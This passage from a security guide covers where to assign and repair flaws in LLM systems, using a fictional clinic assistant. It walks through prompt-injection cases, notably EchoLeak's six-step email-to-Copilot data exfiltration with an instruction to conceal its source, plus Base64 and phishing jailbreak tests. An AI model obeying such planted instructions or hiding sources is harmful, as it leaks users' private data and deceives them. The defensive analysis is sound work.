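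The 41 vulnerabilities are 1.4% of all those collected but 35% of the relevant ones, so anyone quoting a percentage should specify the denominator. They can't be identified from the CWE label on a vulnerability record, so Shifat and colleagues gave advisories a second set of labels.

Ma and colleagues sorted the 41 by what happens to the model's output.

| Category | What goes wrong | Count | Example |
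|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | Software runs code that the model wrote | 20 | LangChain's LLMMathChain |
| Generated queries | A database runs a query that the model wrote | 7 | LlamaIndex |
| Agent or tool actions | The model chooses a privileged tool or its inputs | 7 | mcp-markdownify-server |
| Output rendering | A page displays the model's output unsafely | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT |
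| Output parsing or dispatch | A program reads structured output unsafely | 3 | vLLM's tool-call parser |

Each category corresponds to a place where the output takes effect, and that place is usually a good candidate for the repair.

More than half of the 41 (51.2%) were rated critical in severity. In the body of the paper, this share is 28.8 percentage points above the average for LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities and 35.1 points above the average for conventional ones. The abstract gives 15.5 and 30.3 points instead. The body's figures are better to use because they appear with the comparison itself. The body also gives 15.5 as a gap in repair rates, so that number may have been copied into the abstract by mistake.

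The high ratings don't show that a model makes a given flaw worse, because nearly half of the 41 vulnerabilities involve running generated code, which tends to get a high rating in any software. Milder failures, such as a rude answer, rarely get a CVE number.

### Why automated repairs fail more often

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI systems could repair the 116 vulnerabilities. They tried all 20 combinations of five repair programs and four language models. A repair counted as successful only if the software still built, every version of the attack failed, and its ordinary functions still worked.

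On average, the 20 combinations repaired 25.8% of the vulnerabilities that needed the model and 36.6% of those in the LLM-ecosystem group. Every combination did worse on the first group, though sometimes only slightly. The best combination repaired 53.7% of the first group and 56% of the second. Newer models may well raise both rates.

The developers' own repairs were larger for vulnerabilities that needed the model, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14. Before adjustment, the odds of a successful automated repair were 0.58 times as high for these vulnerabilities as for the others. The ratio was 0.78 after the researchers adjusted for all the other factors they considered, such as programming language and severity, so some of the difficulty probably comes from those factors rather than from the model's involvement.

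In two of the failed repairs, the fix was in the wrong place. In LlamaIndex, a model wrote SQL database queries, and the software ran them in SQLite, a small database program. An attacker could get the model to write an "ATTACH DATABASE" command, which created files on the server. The repair program added a filter that rejected queries containing dangerous words, but this also blocked harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead configured SQLite to block the action itself, however the query was written.

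In ChuanhuChatGPT, the model's output could contain a script that ran in a user's browser. The repair program cleaned messages at an early stage, but messages in one format skipped that stage and reached the page. The developers instead cleaned every message just before display. In both cases, the successful repair was at the point where the output took effect.

### From a CVE to an AI threat

An analyst may also start with a known flaw in ordinary software and need to work out what it means for an AI system. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* does this by tracing a CVE to the SAIF component that contains the affected software, and from there to an AI threat. Its example is Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for fast access.

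The trace depends on what the system uses Redis for. Suppose a flaw in Redis lets an outsider read and change whatever it holds. The clinic could use Redis in any of the invented ways below, and the same CVE would lead to a different threat in each.

| What Redis holds | Place on Google's map | Main AI threat |
|---|---|---|
| Letters waiting for fine-tuning | Data and model storage | Data poisoning |
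| Passages for the retrieval index | Retrieved content, in the agent extension | Planted facts and prompt injection |
| Recent conversations with staff | Application | Disclosure of patients' details |

The clinic's data flow diagram shows this connection, which a CVE record cannot include because its writer does not know how each customer uses the product. If the diagram shows that Redis holds nothing sensitive, the clinic could reasonably repair something else first.

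In all three cases, whoever maintains Redis makes the repair by installing the corrected version. If the clinic filed the finding under "data poisoning" and sent it to the person in charge of the letters, that person might check every letter and leave the database unpatched. The CVE should stay with the software that contains the flaw, and the AI threat should be recorded as its consequence.

OWASP's guide also shows that the groups on a map don't reliably identify an owner. It sorts its tests into application, model, infrastructure and data groups. In the OWASP repository, the test for poisoned training sets is in the model group and the test for fine-tuning poisoning is in the infrastructure group. Neither is in the data group, though the clinic would probably give both tests to the people who control the folder of letters.

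### The case for placing prompt injection in the model

Security specialists disagree about which component prompt injection belongs to. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued for treating prompt injection as a property of language models.

Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately. The database therefore never runs the input as a command.

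A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token, whether the text came from a developer or a stranger. Developers can train a model to favour some instructions, mark outside text, or try to detect attacks. David C argues that each of these methods imposes a distinction that the technology doesn't make. He therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel makes a similar argument, calling prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem.

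David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C thinks nobody can fully fix it in a language model. He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call. His argument applies to current models, but a future design might separate instructions from data.

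David C concludes that if the model can't be made safe, the people who build systems around it have to limit the damage with rules that don't depend on a model, rather than rely on the model's developer to fix the problem. He recommends a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The clinic's model would then be unable to open patients' records while it was reading a letter from outside. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

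### The case for blaming the software that trusts the output

Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that prompt injection is usually a way of delivering an attack and "almost never the root cause". He considers the real flaw to be whatever lets the injection do harm. He also complains that confusion over the term leads developers to fix the wrong things first and costs bounty hunters, including him, money.

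The LlamaIndex repair supports his view. Once the database refuses to attach files, an attacker gains nothing by getting the model to write the command to attach one. The developers could test the repair without knowing every possible hostile prompt. All the developers' repairs that Ma and colleagues studied were changes to the software that connects the model to the rest of the system. However, their dataset could only include flaws that somebody had repaired in software, so it can't show how many flaws have no such repair.

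Some harm occurs even when no downstream software is faulty. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets the job's requirements, when the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it for an interview. The model's verdict is itself the harm, and no database or web page can reject it as malformed. The clinic has the same problem if text in a letter causes the model to leave an allergy out of a summary, because the summary still looks ordinary to the receptionist.

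In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) disagrees with Thacker and argues that it is. He first compares the opposing view to saying that a hose carrying poisoned water into a garden is not the vulnerability. His subtitle, "Not all vulnerabilities have patches", points to a weakness in that view, since a flaw can be real even if nobody knows how to remove it.

### What the dispute means for the person who has to fix it

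The two sides mostly agree on what a system's builder should do. Both would have the clinic restrict its tools and check the model's output, but they disagree about what to record and whom to tell.

If prompt injection belongs to the model, the clinic should report each successful attack to the model's developer, who may improve the training but can't promise a complete fix. The danger is that the clinic then waits for a better model. If it belongs to the software that trusts the model's output, every application needs its own fix, and the developer of a model that readily follows strangers' instructions has less reason to improve it. A harmless injection would also not count as a vulnerability, although the clinic might later add a tool that makes the same injection harmful.

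MITRE's CWE-1427 concerns the model's input, and its CWE-1426 concerns a product's failure to check the model's output. But in *CWE-1426*, MITRE discourages people from using that number for real vulnerabilities, so a flaw in output handling is likely to appear under an older label with no reference to the model, such as code injection.

Vendors sometimes accept prompt injection as a flaw in their own product. One example is CVE-2026-96893, which GCVE lists under CWE-1427. Under certain conditions, a logged-in GitLab user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions, and the agent might then run commands that appeared to come from other people. GitLab fixed the part of its own software that assembles the conversation for the model. CIRCL, another vulnerability database, lists 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. One of them only reveals an assistant's hidden instructions, which could help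 an attacker write a better injection.

The most useful approach is to record the model's tendency to obey outside text as a cause and to assign the repair to the software where the model's output takes effect. When the answer itself causes the harm, there is no software component to repair, so the finding should go to whoever decided the system could rely on the answer. That person can require a human check or drop the feature. The AI Exchange, an OWASP guide to AI security, likewise holds whoever builds and deploys a system responsible by default, and divides the responsibility when another company hosts some of the components.

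### A decision procedure

An analyst can use these steps for each finding:

1. Write out the attack as a series of data flows, from the attacker's input to the harm.
2. Ask whether the attack needs the model to act. If it doesn't, assign the finding to the component with the faulty code or setting, and go to step 5.
3. If it does, find where the model's output takes effect, such as in a database, a tool or a web page.
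4. Look for a fixed rule that would prevent the harm there without blocking ordinary work, and assign the finding to the component that can enforce it. If no such rule exists, assign the finding to whoever decided to rely on the output.
5. Name a person who can make the repair. If only a supplier can make it, report the flaw to the supplier and put a temporary control in the nearest component that the organisation runs itself.
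6. Record where the attack entered and where somebody could have noticed it. If those components have mistakes of their own, open separate findings for them.

The procedure works less well when no component is faulty on its own. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, depended on how several components worked together, and a flaw like that may need to be assigned to more than one component.

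### One flaw in the clinic's assistant

The clinic's tests found that the account behind the patient-record interface could edit every record. Suppose the interface accepts database queries that the model writes. The analyst puts an instruction in a test letter, the model writes a query that deletes the penicillin allergy from a fictional patient's record, and the interface runs the query.

The letter enters at flow 5 and passes through the index into the prompt. The model returns a query at flow 10, which reaches the interface at flow 11 and takes effect in the records database. The attack works only if the model acts, because the hospital that sent the letter has no other way to reach the records.

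The analyst then looks for a fixed rule. The orchestrator could reject any query containing the word "update" or "delete", but this would repeat the mistake in the failed LlamaIndex repair. It would block a harmless search that used a column called "last update", and an attacker might find a command that the list had missed. A better rule is to give the interface's account read-only access to the records. The assistant does not need to edit records, so this should not affect the staff.

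| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The assistant can change patients' records |
| Entered | Document loader, through a referral letter |
| Needs the model? | Yes, the model writes the query |
| Takes effect | Records database, through the patient-record interface |
| Component responsible | Patient-record interface |
| Repair | Make the interface's account read-only |
| Owner | The administrator who sets its permissions |
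| Could be noticed | In the logs, which record each tool call |

The clinic can make the repair by changing a setting, so it doesn't have to wait for the supplier that wrote the interface, or for a model that never follows instructions in letters.

To test the repair, the analyst should send the saved query straight to the interface, because the model may not write it again. The database should refuse the query every time. Ma and colleagues tested repairs in much the same way, by replaying fixed malicious outputs without a live model. The analyst should also run several ordinary searches, including one that uses the "last update" column, to check that the assistant still works.

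Even with read-only access, a letter can still cause the model to look up another patient. This is a separate finding and belongs to the orchestrator.

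## Finding weaknesses that lie between components

The clinic has repaired the flaws it found in each component, but its assistant may still be insecure, because components that are each secure can leak data or let an attacker in when connected. A team could therefore fix every flaw it found in all ten components and still have no good reason to think that patients' records are safe. This is the most serious objection to examining a system component by component, and computer scientists proved a version of it decades ago.

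### Secure devices that leak when connected

*Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives a small example. A device takes two secret bits, H1 and H2, and combines them with a random bit, R:

L = H1 ⊕ H2 ⊕ R

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The device publishes L and sends R to a secret output. Because R is random, L is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret bits are, so the public learns nothing from it. Now suppose someone connects the secret output to the second secret input, so that H2 equals R:

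L = H1 ⊕ R ⊕ R = H1

The two copies of R cancel out, and the device publishes H1. The device still works as designed, and the new wire only joins one secret connection to another. An inspector who checked the device and the wire separately would find nothing wrong.

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, analysed an earlier example by Daryl McCullough. Each of two machines answers every secret message with another secret message, after an unpredictable delay. When a public "cancel" request arrives, a machine with no unanswered messages may report that there is nothing to cancel. An outsider learns only that the machine has caught up, which could happen after any number of secret messages. McCullough then connected the machines so that each one's answers went to the other. A single secret message from outside starts an exchange that never ends, so one machine always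 has an unanswered message. If both report at the same moment that there is nothing to cancel, the outsider knows that nobody has sent a secret message.

Each machine alone satisfies generalized noninterference, but the connected pair does not. This property roughly means that whatever an outsider sees could have happened with any secret input. McLean traced the problem to feedback, in which a system's output returns to it as input. The property still holds when data passes from one system to the next without returning. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) also proved this in *The composability of non-interference*, and gave a way to connect systems that preserves the property even with feedback.

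Some stricter properties still hold under feedback. One is restrictiveness, which *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) recommended for this reason. Another is separability, which keeps secret and public activity completely independent. The clinic could have separability only by using one assistant for outside letters and another for patients' records, but much of the assistant's value comes from combining the letters with the records.

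The clinic's assistant contains feedback, because the orchestrator runs the model's tool call and puts the result into the model's next prompt. The theorems rule out the argument that a system must be secure because each of its parts is. They don't show that the assistant leaks, because they concern idealised machines and what outsiders can infer, not hostile instructions in a letter.

Anderson also describes a failure that needs no feedback. Under an old American grading scheme, a system graded B3 could handle data from Unclassified to Secret, or from Confidential to Top Secret, but no system could handle both Unclassified and Top Secret. Two permitted systems, joined at the Secret level, together covered the forbidden range. Similarly, none of the clinic's components links outside senders directly to patients' records, but the loader, index, orchestrator and record interface together do.

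### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a related argument about accidents in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A single part can be reliable, but safety depends on how the parts interact. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. As its legs unfolded, they produced a brief false signal that engineers had expected. The software treated such signals as proof of landing, so it probably shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Both the legs and the software met their specifications, so replacing either with a more reliable version would not have helped.

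Leveson's argument is more worrying for security than for accidents. An unlucky combination of events may be too rare to matter as an accident, but an attacker can look for it and set it up on purpose.

### Evidence from AI systems

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts published attacks into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. It concludes that many attacks cross several stages and that defences for one stage rarely combine to protect the whole system. For example, training a model not to repeat its training data doesn't stop an index from showing documents to the wrong people, and access rules on the index don't protect a password in the developer's instructions. The survey also warns that safe components can interact unsafely when a model chains them together.

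The survey covers representative papers and is not a full count of attacks. It is good evidence that researchers know many ways to combine weaknesses, but not that most real attacks combine them.

In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) tested whether models treat text they have decoded or inferred as permission to act. He listed 41 such patterns and tested 32, mostly on three commercial models, between August and September 2025. Each test had 50 or 100 trials per model, and each trial began in a new session with the provider's default settings.

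In one test, Schwarz gave the model a sentence in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and asked it only to decode the sentence. He presented the same text either as a riddle or as code to analyse, and counted how often the model went beyond decoding. In another test, he asked for a phishing email but misspelled "phishing". The table gives the number of trials out of 100.

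| Model | Went beyond decoding, riddle | Went beyond decoding, code analysis | Wrote the phishing email |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 35 | 0 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 | 0 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 0 | 99 |

The Base64 results show why testing a model alone can mislead. Testing these models only with the code-analysis prompt would have found no problem in 300 trials, but an orchestrator that worded its prompts more like the riddle could still have triggered one. The phishing result shows a mismatch between two components. A filter that looked for the exact word would let the request through, but the model would still understand it.

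However, Schwarz used only text, and the models had no tools and no way to run their output. To imitate a component that reads text from images, he gave the model the text that such a component would have produced. One of the nine patterns he did not test was the unverified passing of trust from one module to another, which matters most here. His results therefore show how a model might contribute to a failure between components, but they don't show such a failure in a complete system. The models are also old now, so the rates may have changed.

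*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu et al., 2026) demonstrates attacks on systems with several components. One attack combined an ordinary software flaw with a hardware fault to get a harmful prompt past two protective components and into the model. Another altered a database so that an agent sent a user's private data to a malicious application. The paper's method starts with the system's design, the attacker's goal and the attacker's level of access, then searches a collection of known weaknesses for a combination that would work. Some combinations need privileged or hardware access that few attackers have, but the attacks show that a team can't judge a protective model without considering the software and machines that run it.

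### EchoLeak, component by component

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails, files and chats to answer questions. An outsider could email an employee and later receive private data from Copilot without the employee clicking anything. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) described how his team at Aim Labs found the flaw.

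The attack went through six parts of the system. The table infers the assumption behind each part from the way the attack worked.

| Part | Assumption | What happened | Change that would have stopped this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection filter | Hostile instructions look like instructions to an AI | The email addressed its human reader and never mentioned AI | Recognise this wording |
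| Retrieval | Relevant messages are safe to put in a prompt | The outsider's email joined internal data in the prompt | Keep outside emails away from internal data |
| Model | Instructions in the prompt come from someone entitled to give them | The model put private data into a web address | None that is fully reliable |
| Link filter | Outside links use the usual format | The model wrote the link in another valid format | Recognise every valid format |
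| Chat page | Images in an answer are safe to fetch | The browser requested the "image", and the request contained the data | Do not load or link to addresses that the model writes |
| List of approved sites | Approved sites do not pass data to other sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service forwarded the request to the attacker | Remove the service from the list |

The attackers also had to get the email into the prompt. Ravia's team wrote a long email covering many workplace topics, so that at least one passage would match whatever the employee asked. They also included an instruction telling the reader not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer did not name it as a source.

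Any of the five changes in the table would have stopped this attack, but some would have been easy to get around. An attacker could reword the email to get past an improved filter. Removing the Teams service would still have let the data leak through SharePoint, if the employee first accepted an invitation, or through an ordinary link, if the employee clicked on it.

The best single change would probably have been to make the chat page display any web address from the model as plain text. Neither the image nor a clickable link would then have worked, whatever the email said. Amazon fixed a similar weakness in its Q Business assistant by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). Copilot would have lost some useful links, but separate software could have added links to the documents Copilot had retrieved. Keeping outside emails away from internal data would have been equally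 effective against this attack, but it would have prevented employees from asking questions that involved both.

EchoLeak only partly supports the objection, because some of the components involved were faulty on their own. A programmer who tested the link filter against the full Markdown format, a simple notation for formatting text, could have found the gap. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) classifies the Teams step as server-side request forgery, a known weakness in which a server fetches an address that an attacker chooses. But there are good reasons for a preview service to fetch outside addresses and for a list of approved sites to include Microsoft's own, and the danger came from using the two together.

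Microsoft learned of the flaw in January 2025, fixed it in May, and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft described it as "AI command injection" in an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). A count of vulnerabilities by type would therefore record the six-part chain as a single injection flaw.

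Fixing one attack chain does not prevent similar ones. In February 2024, a researcher found an earlier attack on Copilot, in which an email made Copilot retrieve private messages and hide them in a link. Microsoft fixed that in July 2024, and Aim Labs found EchoLeak about six months later. In June 2025, researchers reported ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a customer's own monitoring might not have recorded the theft.

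### Assumptions and guarantees

These attacks show that a team should examine the connections between components as carefully as the components themselves. The list of components is still useful, because explaining EchoLeak requires listing both its parts and the connections between them.

The clinic can begin by writing down what each component assumes and guarantees. An assumption is a condition that must hold for the component to work safely, and a guarantee is what the component's owner promises about its output. McLean describes a formal version in which a specification states how a system must behave and which inputs it expects. If the system receives any other input, it can do anything and still meet its specification.

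The owner of the receiving component should write the assumption, and the owner of the sending component should write the guarantee without seeing the assumption. If one person writes both, the two statements will probably match even when the software does not. The table compares some of the clinic's flows after the repairs to its individual components.

| Flow | What the receiver assumes | What the sender guarantees | Match? |
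|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Front end to orchestrator | The request identifies one patient | The user's identity and the text the user typed | No |
| 6. Loader to index | Each passage has a source and access label | The loader copies both from the document | Yes |
| 8. Index to orchestrator | Passages contain information, not instructions | Passages resemble the query, and the user may read them | No |
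| 10. Inference server to orchestrator | Output may be hostile | Text of any kind | Yes, if the orchestrator checks it |
| 12. Record interface to orchestrator | The email address belongs to the patient | The address is the last one that staff entered | No |
| 15. Orchestrator to logs | Entries are safe to display | Exact copies of prompts and outputs | No |

The mismatch at flow 3 undermines an earlier repair, which made the orchestrator reject tool calls about any patient other than the one in the request. The receptionist types a name, and the model turns it into a patient number, so a hidden instruction in a letter could make the model choose another patient's number. The orchestrator would then compare the model's tool call with the model's own choice, and the check would pass. The clinic can fix this by having the receptionist select the patient from a list in the front end, which would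 send the number directly to the orchestrator.

Matching every assumption with a guarantee would still not prove that the assistant keeps secrets. McLean points out that this kind of specification describes single runs of a system, whereas noninterference depends on comparing one run with other possible runs. An owner may also mistakenly promise something that the component does not do.

### Checking each crossing

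Twelve of the clinic's twenty flows cross a trust boundary. Labelling each flow with its least trustworthy source identifies five more, flows 4, 6, 8, 15 and 20, which carry outside text or the downloaded model without crossing a boundary. Flow 3 is among the three that remain, so an analyst who checked only the crossings would have missed the problem with patient numbers.

For each flow, the analyst should find out who can influence the data, which check applies, and what the receiver does if the check fails or takes too long. If a service keeps running when its filter is unavailable, an attacker has a reason to overload the filter.

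The analyst also needs to confirm that the check and the receiver interpret the data the same way. Copilot's link filter recognised fewer link formats than the page that displayed the answer. In Schwarz's Base64 test, a filter that checked only the encoded text would have missed a sentence that the model could decode. The clinic should therefore check text after the last conversion, in the form the next component will use.

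Tests of a connection should use the real components on both sides. Programmers often test a component with a stand-in for its neighbour, but they write the stand-in to behave as they expect the neighbour to. A stand-in for the clinic's front end might always supply a patient number, and the test would pass even though the real front end supplies only a name.

### Tracing paths through the clinic's assistant

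Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical. Ten components form 45 pairs and 120 triples. Testing all 165 could still miss an attack like EchoLeak, which went through six parts, and there are 210 ways to choose six components out of ten. Most combinations are also uninteresting, since only nine of the clinic's pairs exchange data directly and only 18 of its triples form a connected group.

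It is more practical to start with untrusted input and follow it to an action that could do harm. Willison (2025), in a post on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes a quick way to find the most dangerous systems. He warns about any system that can access private data, receive text from attackers and send data out. The clinic's assistant can do all three, through its record interface, document loader and message-sending tool respectively.

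| Starting point | Flows | Possible harm | Where to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letter | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 9, 10, 13, 14 | A message contains another patient's record | Check the patient number at flow 11 |
| Referral letter | 5, 6, 8, 15, 16 | A script in the letter runs in the IT contractor's browser | Display log entries as plain text |
| Referral letter | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 4, 2, 18, 19, 20 | A false dose enters a draft letter and later the model's weights | Keep the assistant's drafts out of the fine-tuning folder |
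| Change of address | Outside the diagram, then 12, 13, 14 | An attacker receives a patient's messages | Confirm the change with the patient |

The path from a letter to a message passes through flows 9 and 10 twice, once to fetch the record and once to write the message. An analyst who stopped at the first repeated flow would find that a letter can trigger a message, but might miss that the message can contain a record. Analysts should therefore trace paths around each loop at least once.

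In the attack through the logs, the orchestrator copies the letter's text into a prompt, the logs keep the prompt, and the contractor opens it in a browser. The clinic's prompt injection tests would not have found this attack, because it works even if the model ignores the letter.

The change of address resembles the approved sites in EchoLeak. The message-sending tool now accepts only addresses in the patient's record. Suppose a forged letter says that a patient has a new email address, and a clerk updates the record, as the clinic's procedures require. The receptionist will then approve the patient's reminders because the address matches the record, and the tool will send them to the attacker. Every part has followed its rule, and the attack uses no prompt injection. The clinic can prevent this by confirming each new address through the patient's old phone number or email before the tool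 uses it.

An analyst can assign each repair to the component that enforces the new rule, but should record the whole path alongside the repair. Otherwise, someone might later remove the address confirmation as a needless delay without knowing that the message-sending tool depends on it.

### What path tracing can miss

Path tracing covers only what the diagram shows, and the address change began outside it. Customers of a hosted assistant can see and control less of the system. A Copilot customer's diagram would probably have shown Copilot as one box, and Ravia believes no setting available to customers would have prevented EchoLeak. The clinic should ask its suppliers which outside services their products contact, and mark as unknown any part of a path it can't see.

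Components can also affect each other without exchanging data. If the inference server and the logs share a disk, a flood of long prompts could fill the disk and stop the clinic from recording an attack. A shared password could let someone who breaks into one program use another. The clinic can look for these cases by listing the machines, accounts and storage that components share, then asking what would happen if one component used up or took control of each shared resource.

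Some harm comes from several paths together. One appointment reminder may reveal little, but a year of reminders could reveal a patient's illness. Tracing each message separately would not show this, so the analyst also has to consider what a recipient could learn from everything the assistant sends.

A path shows where data can go, but not how much the data reveals. In Anderson's device, a path runs from the secret input to the public output both before and after someone adds the wire. An analyst might reasonably have accepted that path at first, because the random bit hid the secret. The clinic should write down why it considers each path safe, and check that reason again whenever someone adds a connection.

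Tests of the whole assistant can find some of the remaining problems. The clinic can set up a copy with invented patients, send it letters containing markers, make ordinary requests for several days, and record everything the copy sends out, including web requests that staff would not see. If a marker appears somewhere the diagram shows no path to, the diagram is missing a connection.

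## Ranking the findings and placing controls

The clinic's tests found more than a dozen problems, and a small team can't repair them all in a week. The order should depend on how likely each attack is to succeed, how much harm it would do and what the repair would cost. Updating PyTorch and making the patient-record account read-only are quick and don't disrupt anyone's work, so the clinic should do both at once, without analysis. Controls that cost money or slow staff down are harder to choose between. To compare them, the analyst can draw an attack tree for the assistant as it was before any repairs.

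### Attack trees and attack–defence trees

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it into steps that are simple enough to estimate. The attacker must complete every step below an AND node, but only one of the steps below an OR node. According to the survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), Weiss proposed the idea as "threat logic trees", and Schneier, Salter and Moore made it popular. An attack–defence tree adds the defender's countermeasures beside the steps they are meant to stop.

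Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack-Defense Trees*, give the example of an attack on a server. The attacker has three alternatives:

- An insider attack, which needs both a connection to the internal network (€100) and a colleague's login (€200).
- Stealing the server (€400).
- An attack from outside, which a firewall counters.

The analyst works from the bottom up, adding the costs at an AND node and taking the lowest cost at an OR node. The example treats the firewall as fully effective. This rules out the outside attack, so the cheapest attack costs min(100 + 200, 400) = €300.

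Probabilities need different formulas. If p₁ to pₙ are the chances that each step succeeds, and d is the chance that a defence stops a step, then:

- All steps needed: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- Any one step enough: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)
- One step with a defence: P = p × (1 − d)

These formulas assume that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. Kordy and colleagues warn that the bottom-up method gives correct probabilities only when the steps are independent. The second formula also assumes that the attacker tries every alternative. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes a model by Yager in which the attacker picks the alternative most likely to succeed, so P is the largest of the individual chances.

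### Risk scores for a healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi's two 2026 studies of the healthcare assistant with eight trust boundaries both use such trees. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* considers three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to them. The paper gives scores only for the first goal.

For each attack, the analysis lists what must already have gone wrong, what the attacker then does and what harm follows. Likelihood is rated from 1 to 5, based on the technical skill and clinical knowledge the attacker would need. Impact is rated from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The risk score is likelihood multiplied by impact.

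| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted advice on medication | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's details mixed into another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

A harm that could be reached by several paths generally received the likelihood rating of the easiest one. For misdiagnosis, this was prompt injection, rated 4 because the attacker needs neither medical knowledge nor special access. Tampering with the model or the orchestrator was rated only 2 or 3.

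The two researchers assigned the ratings using their own judgement and had yet to ask clinicians and security practitioners to check them. A one-point difference can change the order of the risks. For example, if the likelihood of misdiagnosis were rated 3, its score would be 15 and corrupted medication advice would rank first. The scores also don't measure how much worse one risk is than another, because a likelihood rating of 4 doesn't mean twice the probability of a 2.

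### Scoring the same assistant with CVSS

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi tried to tie likelihood to published data. They used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Its exploitability score combines how close the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), which privileges it requires (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI):

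E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The standard gives each answer a number and multiplies these numbers by 8.22 to get an exploitability score, E. A simple remote attack that needs no login and no help from a user has the maximum E, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89. For each step in their trees, Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for a similar published vulnerability and used its values. They took the highest E at an OR node and the lowest at an AND node, then added a value for the impact of the attacker's goal.

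Nagaraja and Bahsi's scores hardly rank the attacks. Of the 15 branches they scored across the three trees, 13 received 7.5, including prompt injection, model tampering and orchestration errors. Most of these attacks are remote and simple, and all three goals have the same impact value, so a dangerous treatment counts the same as a leaked record. They say the scores are more useful for comparing defences.

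A detailed attack tree for prompt injection starts with the attacker gaining control of the prompt channel in one of five ways: hijacking a user's account, hijacking a user's machine, being a malicious user, stealing an API key or intercepting a web session. The attacker then injects the prompt. Controls are rated by cost, from 1 (a minor change by one engineer) to 4 (a programme for the whole organisation).

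| Defences | Exploitability | Severity | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' machines | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect against all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and separate the text in prompts | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect against all five ways in and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting only users' machines helps little because the attacker can choose another way in. Human approval doesn't lower the score further because getting in is already the hardest step. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) uses a Pareto front, the set of options where improving on one measure means doing worse on another. The last row would not be on it because the third row has the same score for less. Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend human approval as a last resort for actions that could do serious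 harm.

The fall from 7.5 to 5.3 also rests on judgement. The researchers decided, for example, that multi-factor login raises the required privileges from low to high, without testing this on a running system. One of their rules also makes defences look better than they are. When half the ways in are simple and half are complex, they treat the injection that follows as complex. They call this conservative, but a complex attack gets a lower score. In their own illustration, hardening one of two easy ways in lowers the score for the injection, although the attacker could still use the other.

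The clinic would also have to count a sixth way in, because an outsider can reach its prompts by sending a letter. That step is remote and simple and needs no login, so the exploitability of getting in would return to 3.89 however well the clinic protected its staff's accounts and machines.

### One path through the clinic's assistant

Suppose an attacker sends the clinic a letter with a hidden instruction to message a patient's details to the wrong person. All the probabilities here are illustrative:

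1. The loader accepts the letter (0.5).
2. The model follows the instruction (0.4).
3. The tool sends the message (0.5).

The attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. In the clinic's tests, the model followed a harmless instruction in only 6 of 50 runs, so 0.4 allows for an attacker who writes more effective instructions.

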